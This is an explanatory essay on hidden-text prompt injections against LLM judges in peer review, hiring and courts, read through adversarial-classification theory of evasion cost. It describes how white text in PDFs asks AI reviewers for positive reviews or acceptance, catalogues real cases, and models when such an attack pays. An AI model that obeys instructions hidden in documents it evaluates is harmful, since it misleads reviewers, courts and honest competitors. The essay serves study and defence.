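# Adversarial classification theory and hidden-text attacks on LLM judges: does the cost-of-evasion framework predict how cheaply a verdict can be flipped?

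## Documents that carry instructions for AI evaluators

In a hidden-text attack on an AI evaluator, someone tries to get a document a better evaluation by adding text that software reads but people cannot see. For example, a researcher might add a sentence in white letters to the white page of a paper, asking any AI system that reads the paper to praise it. A human reviewer would not notice the sentence, but a chatbot given the file may follow the instruction when it writes a review. Researchers, journalists and courts have found such text in papers, CVs, theses and legal filings.

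Computer scientists have studied a similar contest since 2004, when the first work on adversarial classification examined spam filters. In that theory, a sender looks for the change that gets a message past a classifier with the least effort, while the classifier's operator tries to stop it. The theory wasn't designed for evaluators that can follow instructions in the text they read, and it is an open question how well it predicts the effort needed to turn an AI system's "reject" into an "accept".

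### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that someone has asked to score a document or to accept or reject it. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of 45 studies, write such a judge as a function:

*R* = *P*(*X*, *C*)

*X* is the material to evaluate. *C* is the context, which includes the operator's instructions, the criteria and perhaps some examples of finished evaluations. *R* is the result, which can be a score, a label, a ranking, a choice between candidates or a written rationale. The model's parameters stay fixed during evaluation. The model takes the instructions and the document as input and generates an answer, and other software often extracts the score or label from it.

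The best-documented cases come from peer review. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had an LLM system review every main-track paper that reached full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. Its reviews gave no scores or recommendations, and each paper also received at least two human reviews.

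Much other LLM use in peer review is unofficial. The organisers of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, put some reviewers under a policy that banned LLMs and others under one that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted to using one anyway. An author who hides text for such a reviewer is relying on the reviewer to break the conference's rules.

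*LAMUS* (2026), a paper on legal arguments, lists education among the fields that use LLMs, along with legal reasoning and content moderation. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) describes instructors who hide odd requests in an assignment to catch students who paste the task into a chatbot. Employers use LLMs to sort job applications, and *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) found numerous CVs with hidden text, almost all of it instructions to recommend the candidate.

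Courts tend not to let models decide cases directly. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a technical note from the courts of Minas Gerais in Brazil, covers tools that summarise cases and prepare drafts. It advises staff never to let a tool weigh evidence or decide the merits. Such a tool is not strictly an LLM judge, but a slanted summary can still reach a human judge.

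### The page and the text layer

A PDF is a set of drawing instructions. For each piece of text, the file records the characters and their font, size, colour and position on the page. A viewer uses all of this to draw the page, but a text extractor collects the characters and usually drops the rest. White text on a white background is therefore invisible on the drawn page but appears in the extracted text like any other part of the document.

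Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, call this step flattening. It removes the evidence that a sentence was invisible, so neither the model nor a later safety filter can tell that sentence from one the author meant everyone to read. The mismatch is older than LLMs. *CrackedPDFs* cites earlier security research in which a PDF showed people one text and gave online services another.

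Hidden text does harm when the model treats it as an instruction instead of as part of the paper. This can happen because the operator's instructions and the extracted document reach the model as one stretch of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks where the instructions end and the document begins. Lin and the CIJMG note give the same explanation, that models cannot reliably separate instructions from content. A sentence in the paper that tells a language model what to write therefore looks much like a sentence from the operator.

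Such a sentence is a prompt injection, an instruction in material that a model is meant only to read but may follow. In the notation above, the author controls *X* and has no access to *C*, but a successful injection has the same effect as editing *C*. Injections do not always work. When Lin explicitly asked a model for a negative review, the hidden prompts changed nothing.

A system that reads only images of the pages does not receive white text, because a white letter on white paper has the same pixels as blank paper. The same holds for a system that first converts the page image into words by optical character recognition (OCR). Very faint text may still get through, since Murray found that OCR software can sometimes detect contrasts too slight for the eye. OCR alone keeps white text out but does not reveal that it was there. Finding it requires comparing the words in the image with the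 words in the text layer, as Murray's tool does.

Many systems mix the two routes. The AAAI pilot used OCR to make a text version of each paper, then gave the model both that version and the PDF. The PDF could still expose the model to hidden text if the software that opened it read the text layer. Reviewers who upload papers to a chatbot, and authors who hide text in their papers, will seldom know which route a file takes.

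### How the practice came to light

People were hiding text to manipulate AI systems two years before the practice caused a scandal. In early 2023 a researcher put white text on a personal web page, which led Microsoft's Bing chatbot to give out false information. Murray and Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, credit Mark Riedl with this, while Lin credits Arvind Narayanan. Later that year, job applicants were putting hidden text in their CVs. In December 2024 Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We There Yet?*, tested the technique on peer review. They added tiny white text to conference papers, fed the papers to LLM review systems, and warned that authors could steer the reviews.

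Some authors were already hiding prompts in their papers. Nikkei's *'Positive review only'* (2025), a newspaper investigation, found them in 17 preprints on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before formal review. The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* dates the investigation to 1 July. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University, KAIST, Peking University and Columbia. Most of the papers were in computer science, and the prompts were one to three sentences long.

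Posting the papers on arXiv accidentally exposed the hidden prompts. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review*, on the Blog of the APA, explains that conferences take papers as PDFs, while arXiv also encourages authors to upload the source files and lets anyone download them. In the source, the command that turns a sentence white is visible next to the sentence. The authors had presumably forgotten to remove it. Some deleted the prompt in a later version, but arXiv keeps the earlier ones.

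Lin ran searches on 7 July 2025 and found 18 papers, one more than Nikkei, and sorted their prompts into four types.

| Type | Papers | What the hidden text asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 10 | A favourable review; in two papers, also silence about the negatives |
| Accept paper | 3 | A recommendation to accept, with the reasons supplied |
| Combined | 2 | Both of the above |
| Detailed outline | 3 | A plan for the whole review: which strengths to stress, which trivial weaknesses to admit |

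Ten of the 18 papers carried prompts that requested a favorable review but did not mention acceptance. Most of the prompts took little work to write. The table in Lin's study shows that the 18 papers share six wordings, and seven papers carry exactly the same one. Lin takes this as a sign that authors copied from each other, and one author told the Blog of the APA that the idea came from a post on X.

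The count is weak evidence of how common the practice is, and Lin calls it a lower bound. Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites or in published papers, but an author could add a prompt for the reviewers and remove it before making the paper public. A search would find only the prompts that careless authors left in.

One co-author, a KAIST professor, told Nikkei that the prompt had been inappropriate and that the paper would be withdrawn. A Waseda professor defended the practice as a check on "lazy reviewers" who use AI where conferences ban it. Lin finds this unconvincing, because asking for an odd but harmless phrase would expose those reviewers just as well without benefiting the author. Murray found one preprint with a hidden prompt of this harmless kind, but the prompts in Lin's table all asked for praise or acceptance. ICML answered the defence by comparing the prompts to bribes,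 which are misconduct to offer even though the reviewer is not supposed to accept them.

In May 2026 an AI tool called Galileu flagged hidden instructions in a petition before a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, according to TRT-RS's *Galileo* (2026), a statement by the court that developed the tool. The judge looked at the text himself before ruling, and Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* describes the result as Brazil's first public precedent for punishing lawyers over a prompt injection. The hidden text told an AI system to contest the petition only superficially, so the lawyers seem to have been targeting the other side's software more than the court's.

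*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that a man representing himself in a Connecticut court hid instructions in a filing that July. Someone at the court noticed odd patches of white space, and the judge sanctioned the man. The judge also said that the court does not process documents with AI, so there was no LLM judge for the instructions to influence.

### What counts as a verdict flip

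A verdict flip is a change in the judge's decision, such as from reject to accept, caused by the attacker's alteration. To test for one, an experimenter runs the same judge with the same instructions on both the original and the altered document, then compares the decisions. A single pair of runs is weak evidence because an LLM may answer differently when given the same input again. Al Masoud and colleagues list pooling several runs among the usual ways to reduce this randomness.

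Score inflation is a rise in the score, whether or not the decision changes. Suppose a judge accepts papers that score 6 or more out of 10, and a hidden sentence adds one point to any paper's score. A paper at 5.5 rises to 6.5 and its verdict flips to accept, while a paper at 3 rises to 4 and is still rejected. The outcomes differ because of the gap, which is the distance between a paper's original score and the threshold. The gap is half a point for the first paper and three points for the second.

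An average rise in scores therefore does not measure how many verdicts changed. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports the two figures separately for an attack that rewrites a paper's abstract and uses no hidden text. The rise was 1.31 points on a ten-point scale with one judge, and the attack's success rate was about 38%.

Hidden text can also change what a review says without changing its score, or influence a judge that gives no score. Ye and colleagues measured the wording of reviews separately from the ratings, by checking how many of the points in the injected text appeared in the review. For the main rating results, they trained a second model to estimate a score from each review's text, so the LLM reviewer did not assign those ratings itself.

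In the AAAI pilot, an injection could have directly biased only the wording of the AI review. It could have changed a decision only if a person read the slanted review and believed it. Of the reviewers and chairs who answered the pilot's survey, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, so an injection could have influenced decisions this way, but the opportunity was limited.

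### The comparison with spam

An author can add invisible words to a paper to get it past an LLM judge, much as a spammer can add harmless words common in office mail to get a message past a filter. Both keep the content that matters to them and add text meant for the machine. Murray makes a similar comparison, likening hidden prompts to adversarial examples, which are inputs that look unchanged to a person but lead a classifier to a different answer.

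The two cases differ in ways that affect the cost of evasion. The recipient sees the spammer's extra words, and a sales pitch buried in office chatter probably sells less. White text doesn't change what a human reader of the paper sees. A simple spam filter also adds up the evidence from each word, so every harmless word shifts the total a little. An injected sentence is a command, which may make a judge accept a paper of any quality if the judge follows it, but may have no effect if the judge doesn't.

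To be useful here, a theory of evasion cost would have to predict which edit to a given document flips a given judge's verdict at the lowest cost to the author, and what that cost is. It would also have to predict how the cost changes as the document gets worse and as the author knows less about the judge, and when an author will decide that the flip isn't worth the cost and submit the honest version.

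## The adversarial classification game and its cheapest evasion

The theory of evasion cost began with spam filters, which got worse with use. A new filter usually worked well until spammers learned which words gave their messages away. They then changed the messages, engineers repaired the filter by hand, and the spammers changed the messages again. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described this contest as a game and worked out the attacker's best move. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, their 2018 review of attacks on machine learning, date the field from that paper.

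Spammers change their messages in response to the filter, so the 2004 model gives the spammer goals and costs too. Earlier methods for data that drift over time treat the drift as independent of the filter.

### The players and their payoffs

The game has two players: Classifier, who labels inputs as malicious or innocent, and Adversary, who wants malicious inputs to be labeled innocent. An input *x* is a list of features. For an email, each feature might record whether a particular word occurs. Adversary may replace a malicious input *x* with an altered version *x*′ before Classifier sees it, while innocent inputs arrive unaltered.

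Classifier gains from each correct decision and loses from each mistake. It may also have to pay to measure a feature, which matters in fields such as counter-terrorism, where measurements can require many people and expensive equipment. Reading the words of an email takes almost no resources, so measurement costs don't affect the spam experiments.

Adversary earns something when a malicious input gets through and pays for the alterations. Dalvi and colleagues write *W*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ′) for the cost of changing feature *i* from *x*ᵢ to *x*ᵢ′. An unchanged feature costs nothing, and the cost of the whole alteration is the sum over the features:

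*W*(*x*, *x*′) = Σᵢ *W*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ′)

The gain, Δ*U*, is how much more a malicious input is worth to Adversary when it passes than when Classifier catches it. If the original would pass, Adversary sends it unchanged. Otherwise Adversary looks for the cheapest altered version that passes and sends it only if the changes cost less than the gain. If not, Adversary sends the original, and Classifier catches it.

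When an author submits a paper to an LLM judge, the gain is the value of an acceptance, and the evasion cost is whatever the author spends or loses by submitting the altered paper instead of the version they prefer.

Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on alone. Dalvi and colleagues state that one always exists in a simple version of the game, where each alteration either costs one unit or is impossible. They leave the question open for the general game, where computing an equilibrium would usually take too long because the number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. Instead, they let the players take turns. Classifier trains a filter as if nobody tampered with the mail, Adversary computes the best attack on that filter, and Classifier may then adapt. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and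 Clifton (2010) point out in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* that this Adversary plans against the original filter rather than the adapted one.

### What a change costs

Adding a word to an email takes negligible effort, but changing the message can lose the spammer sales. Dalvi and colleagues note that a spammer won't edit a message so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, build on this idea with a function that assigns a cost to every departure from the email that makes the best sales pitch. Removing the product's name would probably have a higher cost than removing most other words. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues give an extreme case in which a spammer sends a genuine call for papers from a journal, which a filter would hardly ever catch but which would sell nothing.

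Because the total cost is a sum, the cost of adding a word doesn't depend on what else the message contains. Adding ten words of equal cost therefore costs ten times as much as adding one, although a reader might overlook one odd word and give up on a message with ten. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) keeps the weighted sum but allows a cost of zero for changing a feature the attacker doesn't care about and an infinite cost for changing one that must stay as it is. A high but finite cost suits a feature such as the web link that a spam message exists to deliver.

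The attacker's best evasion depends on the cost function as well as the filter. Lowd and Meek observe that if every version of an input costs the attacker the same, every version that passes the filter is equally good. An attacker who already has one such version doesn't need to search for a better one.

### From words to a score

Dalvi and colleagues worked out the attack for naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time. Such a filter learns from labelled mail how often each word occurs in spam and in innocent messages. It then treats the words as independent pieces of evidence, which is the "naive" part, and adds them up as log-odds:

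log [*P*(spam | *x*) / *P*(innocent | *x*)] = log [*P*(spam) / *P*(innocent)] + Σᵢ log [*P*(*x*ᵢ | spam) / *P*(*x*ᵢ | innocent)]

The first term on the right reflects how common spam is overall, and each term in the sum is one feature's contribution. A word equally common in both kinds of mail contributes nothing. A word twice as common in innocent mail contributes the natural logarithm of one half, about −0.7, wherever it appears.

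The filter blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold, and the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the main spam experiment, the filter gained 1 point for a correct decision, lost 1 for missing a spam message, and lost 10 for blocking an innocent one. It should therefore block a message only if the message is more than (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5 times as likely to be spam as innocent. On the logarithmic scale, the threshold is about 1.7.

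On this scale, the gap between a message and the threshold is:

gap(*x*) = log-odds(*x*) − threshold

The filter blocks any message with a positive gap, so the attacker has to reduce the gap to zero. Raising the penalty for blocking innocent mail from 10 to 1,000 raises the threshold from about 1.7 to 6.2, which reduces the gap of every spam message by 4.5. A filter tuned to avoid blocking innocent mail is therefore easier to evade.

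Like naive Bayes, any linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold, so each input has a gap between its total and the threshold.

### The cheapest disguise

Every possible change has a price and lowers the log-odds by some amount, which Dalvi and colleagues write as ΔLO. The attacker wants the cheapest set of changes whose reductions add up to at least the gap. Let δ(*i*, *x*ᵢ′) be 1 if the attacker changes feature *i* to the value *x*ᵢ′, and 0 if not. The problem is then an integer linear program:

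minimise Σ *W*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ′) · δ(*i*, *x*ᵢ′)

subject to Σ ΔLO(*i*, *x*ᵢ′) · δ(*i*, *x*ᵢ′) ≥ gap(*x*)

with at most one new value for each feature. Dalvi and colleagues call the resulting message the minimum cost camouflage of *x*. It is the nearest message to *x* that the filter lets through, if one measures distance by cost.

As an invented example, suppose a blocked message has a gap of 3.0, and the spammer can add four words that lower the log-odds by 1.6, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.4. The two strongest words lower the log-odds by only 2.7, but adding the third brings the total to 3.4, so three words are enough. If each word costs 1, the evasion cost is 3, and with a gain of 20 the attack is worthwhile. If each word costs 8, perhaps because each one puts off many buyers, the evasion cost is 24, which exceeds the gain, so the spammer does better to send the original.

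The same four words give the evasion cost for any other gap:

| Gap | Words needed | Evasion cost at 1 a word | Evasion cost at 8 a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Above 1.6, up to 2.7 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Above 2.7, up to 3.4 | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| Above 3.4, up to 3.8 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| Above 3.8 | No set of words is enough | – | – |

The cost rises in steps as the gap widens, and each step covers a smaller range of gaps than the one before because the spammer uses the strongest words first. If each word costs 8 and the gain is 20, the attack is worthwhile only for gaps up to 2.7.

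When all words cost the same, the attacker can add the strongest ones until the message passes. Unequal costs make the choice harder. Suppose the four words, from strongest to weakest, cost 8, 4, 2 and 1. The weakest word now gives the most value per unit of cost, followed by the 0.7 word, the 1.1 word and the 1.6 word. A spammer who adds words in that order needs all four, at a total cost of 15. Leaving out the 0.7 word still gives 3.1, which is enough, and lowers the cost to 13.

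This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a hiker wants to fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. Here the four words add up to 3.8 and the gap is 3.0, so the spammer can leave out words worth up to 0.8 in total and wants to save as much money as possible. Leaving out the 0.7 word saves 2 and leaving out the 0.4 word saves only 1, but leaving out both would exceed the limit.

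Knapsack problems are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all of them quickly, and the attacker's problem is NP-hard too. Dalvi and colleagues get round this by rounding the log-odds to whole steps, which allows dynamic programming, a method that solves small versions of a problem and builds the answer from them. Let *F*(*i*, *w*) be the lowest cost of reducing the log-odds by *w* steps with only the first *i* features. If *w* is zero or less, the cost is zero. If *w* is positive and there are no features left, the task is impossible. In every other case the attacker compares the options for feature *i*, including leaving it alone, and takes the cheapest:

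*F*(*i*, *w*) = the minimum, over the possible values *x*ᵢ′, of *F*(*i* − 1, *w* − ΔLO(*i*, *x*ᵢ′)) + *W*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ′)

In steps of 0.1, the solution to the example is *F*(4, 30). Without the weakest word, the attacker needs all 30 steps from the other three, which together cost 14. Using the weakest word costs 1 and leaves 26 steps, which the two strongest words supply at a cost of 12. The total is then 13, which is less than 14, so *F*(4, 30) is 13.

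The program stores each result to avoid recomputing it. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of steps in the gap times the total number of values the features can take. Finer steps make the answer more accurate but the calculation slower. In the spam experiments, Adversary took under 5 milliseconds per email when every word carried the same penalty, and about half a second when the penalty depended on word length.

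### Inputs not worth disguising

Some messages are so obviously spam that no disguise could pay for itself. Lemma 4.1 in the 2004 paper identifies many of them without solving the integer program. Take the single change that lowers the log-odds most per unit of cost. If

max (ΔLO / *W*) < gap(*x*) / Δ*U*

then the attacker leaves *x* as it is. The proof is short. No set of changes can be better value than the best single change, so closing the gap costs at least gap(*x*) divided by that best ratio. When the inequality holds, this minimum is more than the gain.

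In the example with equal prices, the gap divided by the gain is 3.0 / 20 = 0.15. At 8 a word, the best ratio is 1.6 / 8 = 0.2, which is above 0.15, so the lemma doesn't rule the attack out, even though the full calculation showed that it costs 24 and loses money. At 12 a word, the ratio falls to about 0.13 and the lemma rules the attack out. The attack stops being profitable at about 6.7 a word, where three words cost 20, but the lemma only rules it out above 10.7. The lemma's threshold is higher because the lemma treats every word as if it were as good as the best one, and the second and third words are weaker.

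If features can vary continuously, the attacker can keep changing whichever one has the highest weight relative to its cost. Lowd and Meek show in *Adversarial Learning* that the lowest-cost attack on a linear classifier then changes only that feature. The evasion cost is therefore exactly proportional to the document's distance from the threshold, so doubling the distance doubles the cost. Words are either present or absent, so for them the relationship is only roughly proportional, as the steps in the table show.

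### The attack on Ling-Spam

Dalvi and colleagues tested the attack on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. For cross-validation, they split the collection into ten parts, trained the filter on nine, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. The attacker gained 20 for each spam message that got through.

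They gave the attacker three different sets of options. In the first, the attacker could only add words, at a cost of 1 each, and could add up to 20. In the second, adding a word cost 0.1 per character, which allowed up to 200 characters. In the third, the attacker could only replace words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary database, at a cost of 1 per replacement. The synonym version represents a spammer who wants the message to keep its meaning.

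The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages the ordinary naive Bayes filter missed, for three penalties for blocking an innocent email.

| Attack | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Added words, 1 per word | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Added words, 0.1 per character | 477 | 477 | 477 |
| Synonyms, 1 per replacement | 408 | 413 | 414 |

At a penalty of 10, the filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after the attacker added words, so each of the 387 messages it had caught was within 20 added words of passing. Replacing words with synonyms got 314 of those 387 (81%) through. The other 73 either had no suitable set of synonyms or needed more replacements than the gain would justify. The lower success rate fits the theory, because synonyms gave the attacker fewer options. Most words have few synonyms, and a synonym can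 replace a suspicious word but can't bring in unrelated innocent ones.

The number of innocent emails that the filter wrongly blocked stayed at 2 throughout, or at 1 with the higher penalties, because the attacker changed only spam and the filter stayed the same. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in another collection of spam. When the attacker added a single good word to each spam message, the share of spam that a naive Bayes filter missed rose from 19% to 50%, with wide variation between runs. Many of those messages must have been only one word away from the threshold.

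The Ling-Spam attack was a simulation in which the attacker knew every weight in the filter, and Dalvi and colleagues chose the prices and the gain. Nobody measured whether an email with 20 stray words would still sell anything. The result is good evidence that the filter's gaps were small compared with how much words could shift its scores, but much weaker evidence of what evasion cost real spammers.

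### Evidence from other classifiers

Lowd and Meek examined the gap more closely in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two filters on about half a million Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled, and rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. On this scale, adding any list of words whose weights sum to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

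An attacker who had never tested the filter could build such a list by comparing public collections of ordinary text and spam. The attack needed 112 words to beat the naive Bayes filter and 149 to beat a maximum entropy filter, which adds up evidence in the same way but learns its weights differently. Lowd and Meek say that less blatant spam might need even fewer words, as one would expect if the cost of evasion rises with the gap. Adding random dictionary words made spam easier to catch, because so many spammers had already used them as padding that the filters counted them as evidence of spam.

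The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody attacked it, but it may be easier to evade because it relied much more heavily on some features. Its strongest indicator of legitimate mail had a weight of −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes. By the reasoning behind Lemma 4.1, the median spam message needs at least eight changes to pass the naive Bayes filter and could need as few as two to pass the maximum entropy filter.

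Researchers then stopped focusing on costs for some years. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, trace the change to the discovery that tiny alterations to an image could fool a classifier. Researchers began to limit the mathematical distance between the original and altered inputs, as a proxy for whether people would notice the change. Kireev and colleagues brought costs back for problems such as fraud detection, where one can ask what it costs a fraudster to switch from an Android phone to an iPhone, but it makes little sense to ask whether the switch is noticeable. They also let the attacker's gain vary, since a fraudster will spend more to disguise a transfer of $2,000 than one of $200. In the Ling-Spam experiment, every message was worth the same 20.

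Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, applied additive costs to detectors of phishing websites. Their data covered 11,055 sites with 30 features each. They assigned a cost of 1 or 2 to changes an attacker could make within days, such as altering a page's links, and 4 or 8 to changes that take weeks or months, such as building up web traffic. They then used a search program to find the exact lowest-cost evasion for 300 phishing sites that four kinds of classifier had all caught.

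The median evasion cost was 2 for every classifier, although their accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%. Three low-cost features accounted for more than 80% of the changes. In tests with one classifier, doubling the cost of the low-cost changes doubled the median evasion cost, while doubling the cost of the high-cost changes had no effect on it because attackers rarely used them.

Allagan and colleagues call this a cost floor. If a single change at the lowest cost can disguise a certain share of the inputs, then at least that share has an evasion cost no higher than the cost of that change. This nearly restates the definition, and they call the proof elementary. The more important finding is that the same few low-cost changes could disguise so many sites from all four classifiers. The data are old and the costs are the researchers' own estimates, so the figure of 2 should not be read as a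 real-world cost.

The analysis also covers attackers who become able to make a new kind of change. The minimum cost of evasion can then only fall or stay the same, because every earlier option is still available. Hidden text gives a paper's author a new kind of change, in addition to improving the writing or overstating the results in the visible text.

### The premises and what they predict

The 2004 model rests on five premises that may or may not hold for LLM judges.

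1. Costs are additive. Each change has its own price, and a larger alteration costs more than a smaller one that it contains. For the part of the paper on defence, Dalvi and colleagues also assume that no change is free.
2. The verdict comes from a score and a threshold. Every input has a gap, and every change closes a definite part of it.
3. The decision rule is fixed and the attacker knows it. Dalvi and colleagues concede that full knowledge is unlikely in practice, but think that each player could make a rough guess about the other. Lowd and Meek call the assumption unrealistic and study attackers who learn by submitting queries.
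4. The defender knows the attacker, including the attacker's costs, gain and strategy. The attack on an ordinary filter works without this premise, but the filter that Dalvi and colleagues design to anticipate the attack needs it. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), a restatement of the model, calls such shared knowledge unrealistic in security, and Rios Insua and colleagues give the reason that adversaries try to conceal information.
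5. Innocent inputs arrive unaltered. Only the sender of a malicious input has a reason to change it. Dalvi and colleagues mention adversaries who also send innocent inputs, or who try to get innocent inputs blocked, as cases for future work.

The main prediction is that if an author could alter two papers in the same ways, the one further below the acceptance threshold should have an evasion cost at least as high as the other's, and usually higher. This follows from the arithmetic for a linear classifier, but it has to be tested for an LLM judge, because nobody has shown that such a judge adds up the evidence in a paper word by word.

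If the prediction holds, most manipulation should also occur in papers just below the threshold, while those far below it should arrive unaltered. Making changes harder, or acceptance less valuable, would narrow the range below the threshold in which authors manipulate their papers. The number of good papers that the judge wrongly rejects should not change, as long as their authors add nothing and the judge stays the same.

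The model also predicts that an altered paper will only just pass, since any change beyond the threshold is wasted. Biggio and Roli think it more reasonable to assume that attackers will make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer, within the limits of what they can change. An author has good reason to overshoot the threshold if they are unsure where it lies or if the extra changes take almost no effort.

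## What an evasion costs when the change is invisible

The first premise of the 2004 model is that every change has a price and that the prices add up. For spam, Lowd and Meek write the cost of departing from the best sales pitch, here called *b*, as:

*a*(*x*) = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

The weight *a*ᵢ is the cost of changing feature *i* by one unit. Lowd and Meek assume that it is positive for every feature, so every extra word adds to the cost.

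For a paper's author, *b* is the version they want people to read. White text doesn't change how the page looks, so a human reviewer still reads *b*. The weight on each hidden word is therefore close to zero, and so is the total for any number of them. Hiding a plan for the whole review does as little damage to the visible paper as hiding a single sentence.

### When every success costs the same

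Lowd and Meek mention this situation as an extreme case. Their attacker wants the cheapest input that gets past the classifier, and they call its cost the minimal adversarial cost:

MAC = min *a*(*x*), over all *x* that the classifier lets through

The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, then sends queries to look for a lower-cost message that also passes. If the cost is constant, every passing message is optimal, so the attacker doesn't need to send any queries.

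This removes the spammer's knapsack problem, because an author who pays nothing per word can add every word that might help.

The remark applies to hidden text with two limits. First, the cost is constant only among files that look the same on the page. An author could also get past the judge by submitting somebody else's excellent paper, but that would defeat the purpose. Second, Lowd and Meek's attacker starts with a message that already passes, whereas the author has only a paper that the judge would reject. The author still has to find some hidden text that works, but doesn't then have to look for shorter or subtler text.

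Lemma 4.1, the test for inputs not worth disguising, also fails when a change costs nothing. As the cost approaches zero, the ratio of score reduction to cost grows without limit, so the lemma no longer rules out any paper, however bad. If some hidden text would flip the verdict, the alteration cost does not deter the author from adding it.

### The costs that remain

The author still has to write or copy the hidden text and put it in the file, which probably takes minutes.

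Trial queries are a second possible cost. An author may want to test the text on a judge, or on a similar model, before relying on it. Attacks that search for a good wording by trial and error can need many such tests. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, a January 2026 paper about rewording abstracts, reports 2,048 queries for its own method. It also cites about 6,400 evaluations for one older attack on language models and about 250,000 model runs for another. An author can avoid trial queries by copying a ready-made instruction and using it untested.

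The third cost is the penalty if someone discovers the hidden text. It has no counterpart in the spam model, where a blocked message simply earns nothing. An author caught hiding text can lose much more than the acceptance.

Together these costs give a new condition for when an attack pays. Let *p* be the chance that the flip occurs and stands, *V* its value to the author, *c* the cost of preparation including any trial queries, *q* the chance of discovery, and *S* the penalty. On average, the author gains by hiding text if

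*pV* > *c* + *qS*

The 2004 rule, to attack if the gain exceeds the cost of the changes, is a special case. In that case, the spammer knows the filter exactly and is certain to succeed, so *p* is 1. There is no penalty for discovery, so *qS* is zero, and *c* is the total cost of the changes.

As an invented example, let *p* = 0.9, *V* = 100, *c* = 1 and *S* = 500. The left side is 90 and the right side is 1 + 500*q*, so they are equal when *q* is 89/500, or about 0.18. The author should expect to gain if the chance of discovery is below about 18%, and to lose if above.

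The break-even chance of discovery is (*pV* − *c*) / *S*. With *V* and *c* as before, other invented values give:

| Chance that the flip occurs and stands | Penalty 100 | Penalty 500 | Penalty 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.098 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.018 | 0.0045 |

The effort of preparation barely affects the author's decision, which depends almost entirely on the chance of success, the chance of discovery and the penalty. If preparation took no effort, the break-even point in the first example would rise only from 0.178 to 0.18.

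The word "stands" matters because discovery often cancels the acceptance too. Suppose 0.9 is only the chance that the judge flips, and discovery always reverses the decision. If the flip and discovery are independent, the chance that the flip occurs and stands is 0.9 × (1 − *q*), and the break-even point falls from 0.18 to about 0.15.

The chance of discovery also grows over time, because a published file stays available. If readers had a 2% chance of noticing the text each year, the chance of discovery within ten years would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. An attack that looks safe in the year of submission could therefore be too risky over a decade.

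An author whose paper would have been accepted anyway gains nothing from hidden text and still runs the risk. Most authors don't know in advance whether their paper would be accepted, so *p* can't be higher than the chance that it would be rejected without the hidden text.

### The retraction of November 2026

In October 2026 the journal *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* published an article that contained instructions to AI reviewers. *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026) reports that the article's five authors work at Northeast Forestry University in China. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Montreal, drew attention to the article on LinkedIn. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, opened an investigation.

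By 19 November the publisher had retracted the article for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Citing the website Retraction Watch, the news digest Tomorrow's Publisher reports in *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) that the authors confirmed adding the hidden text, which was in the data availability statement, to a revised manuscript.

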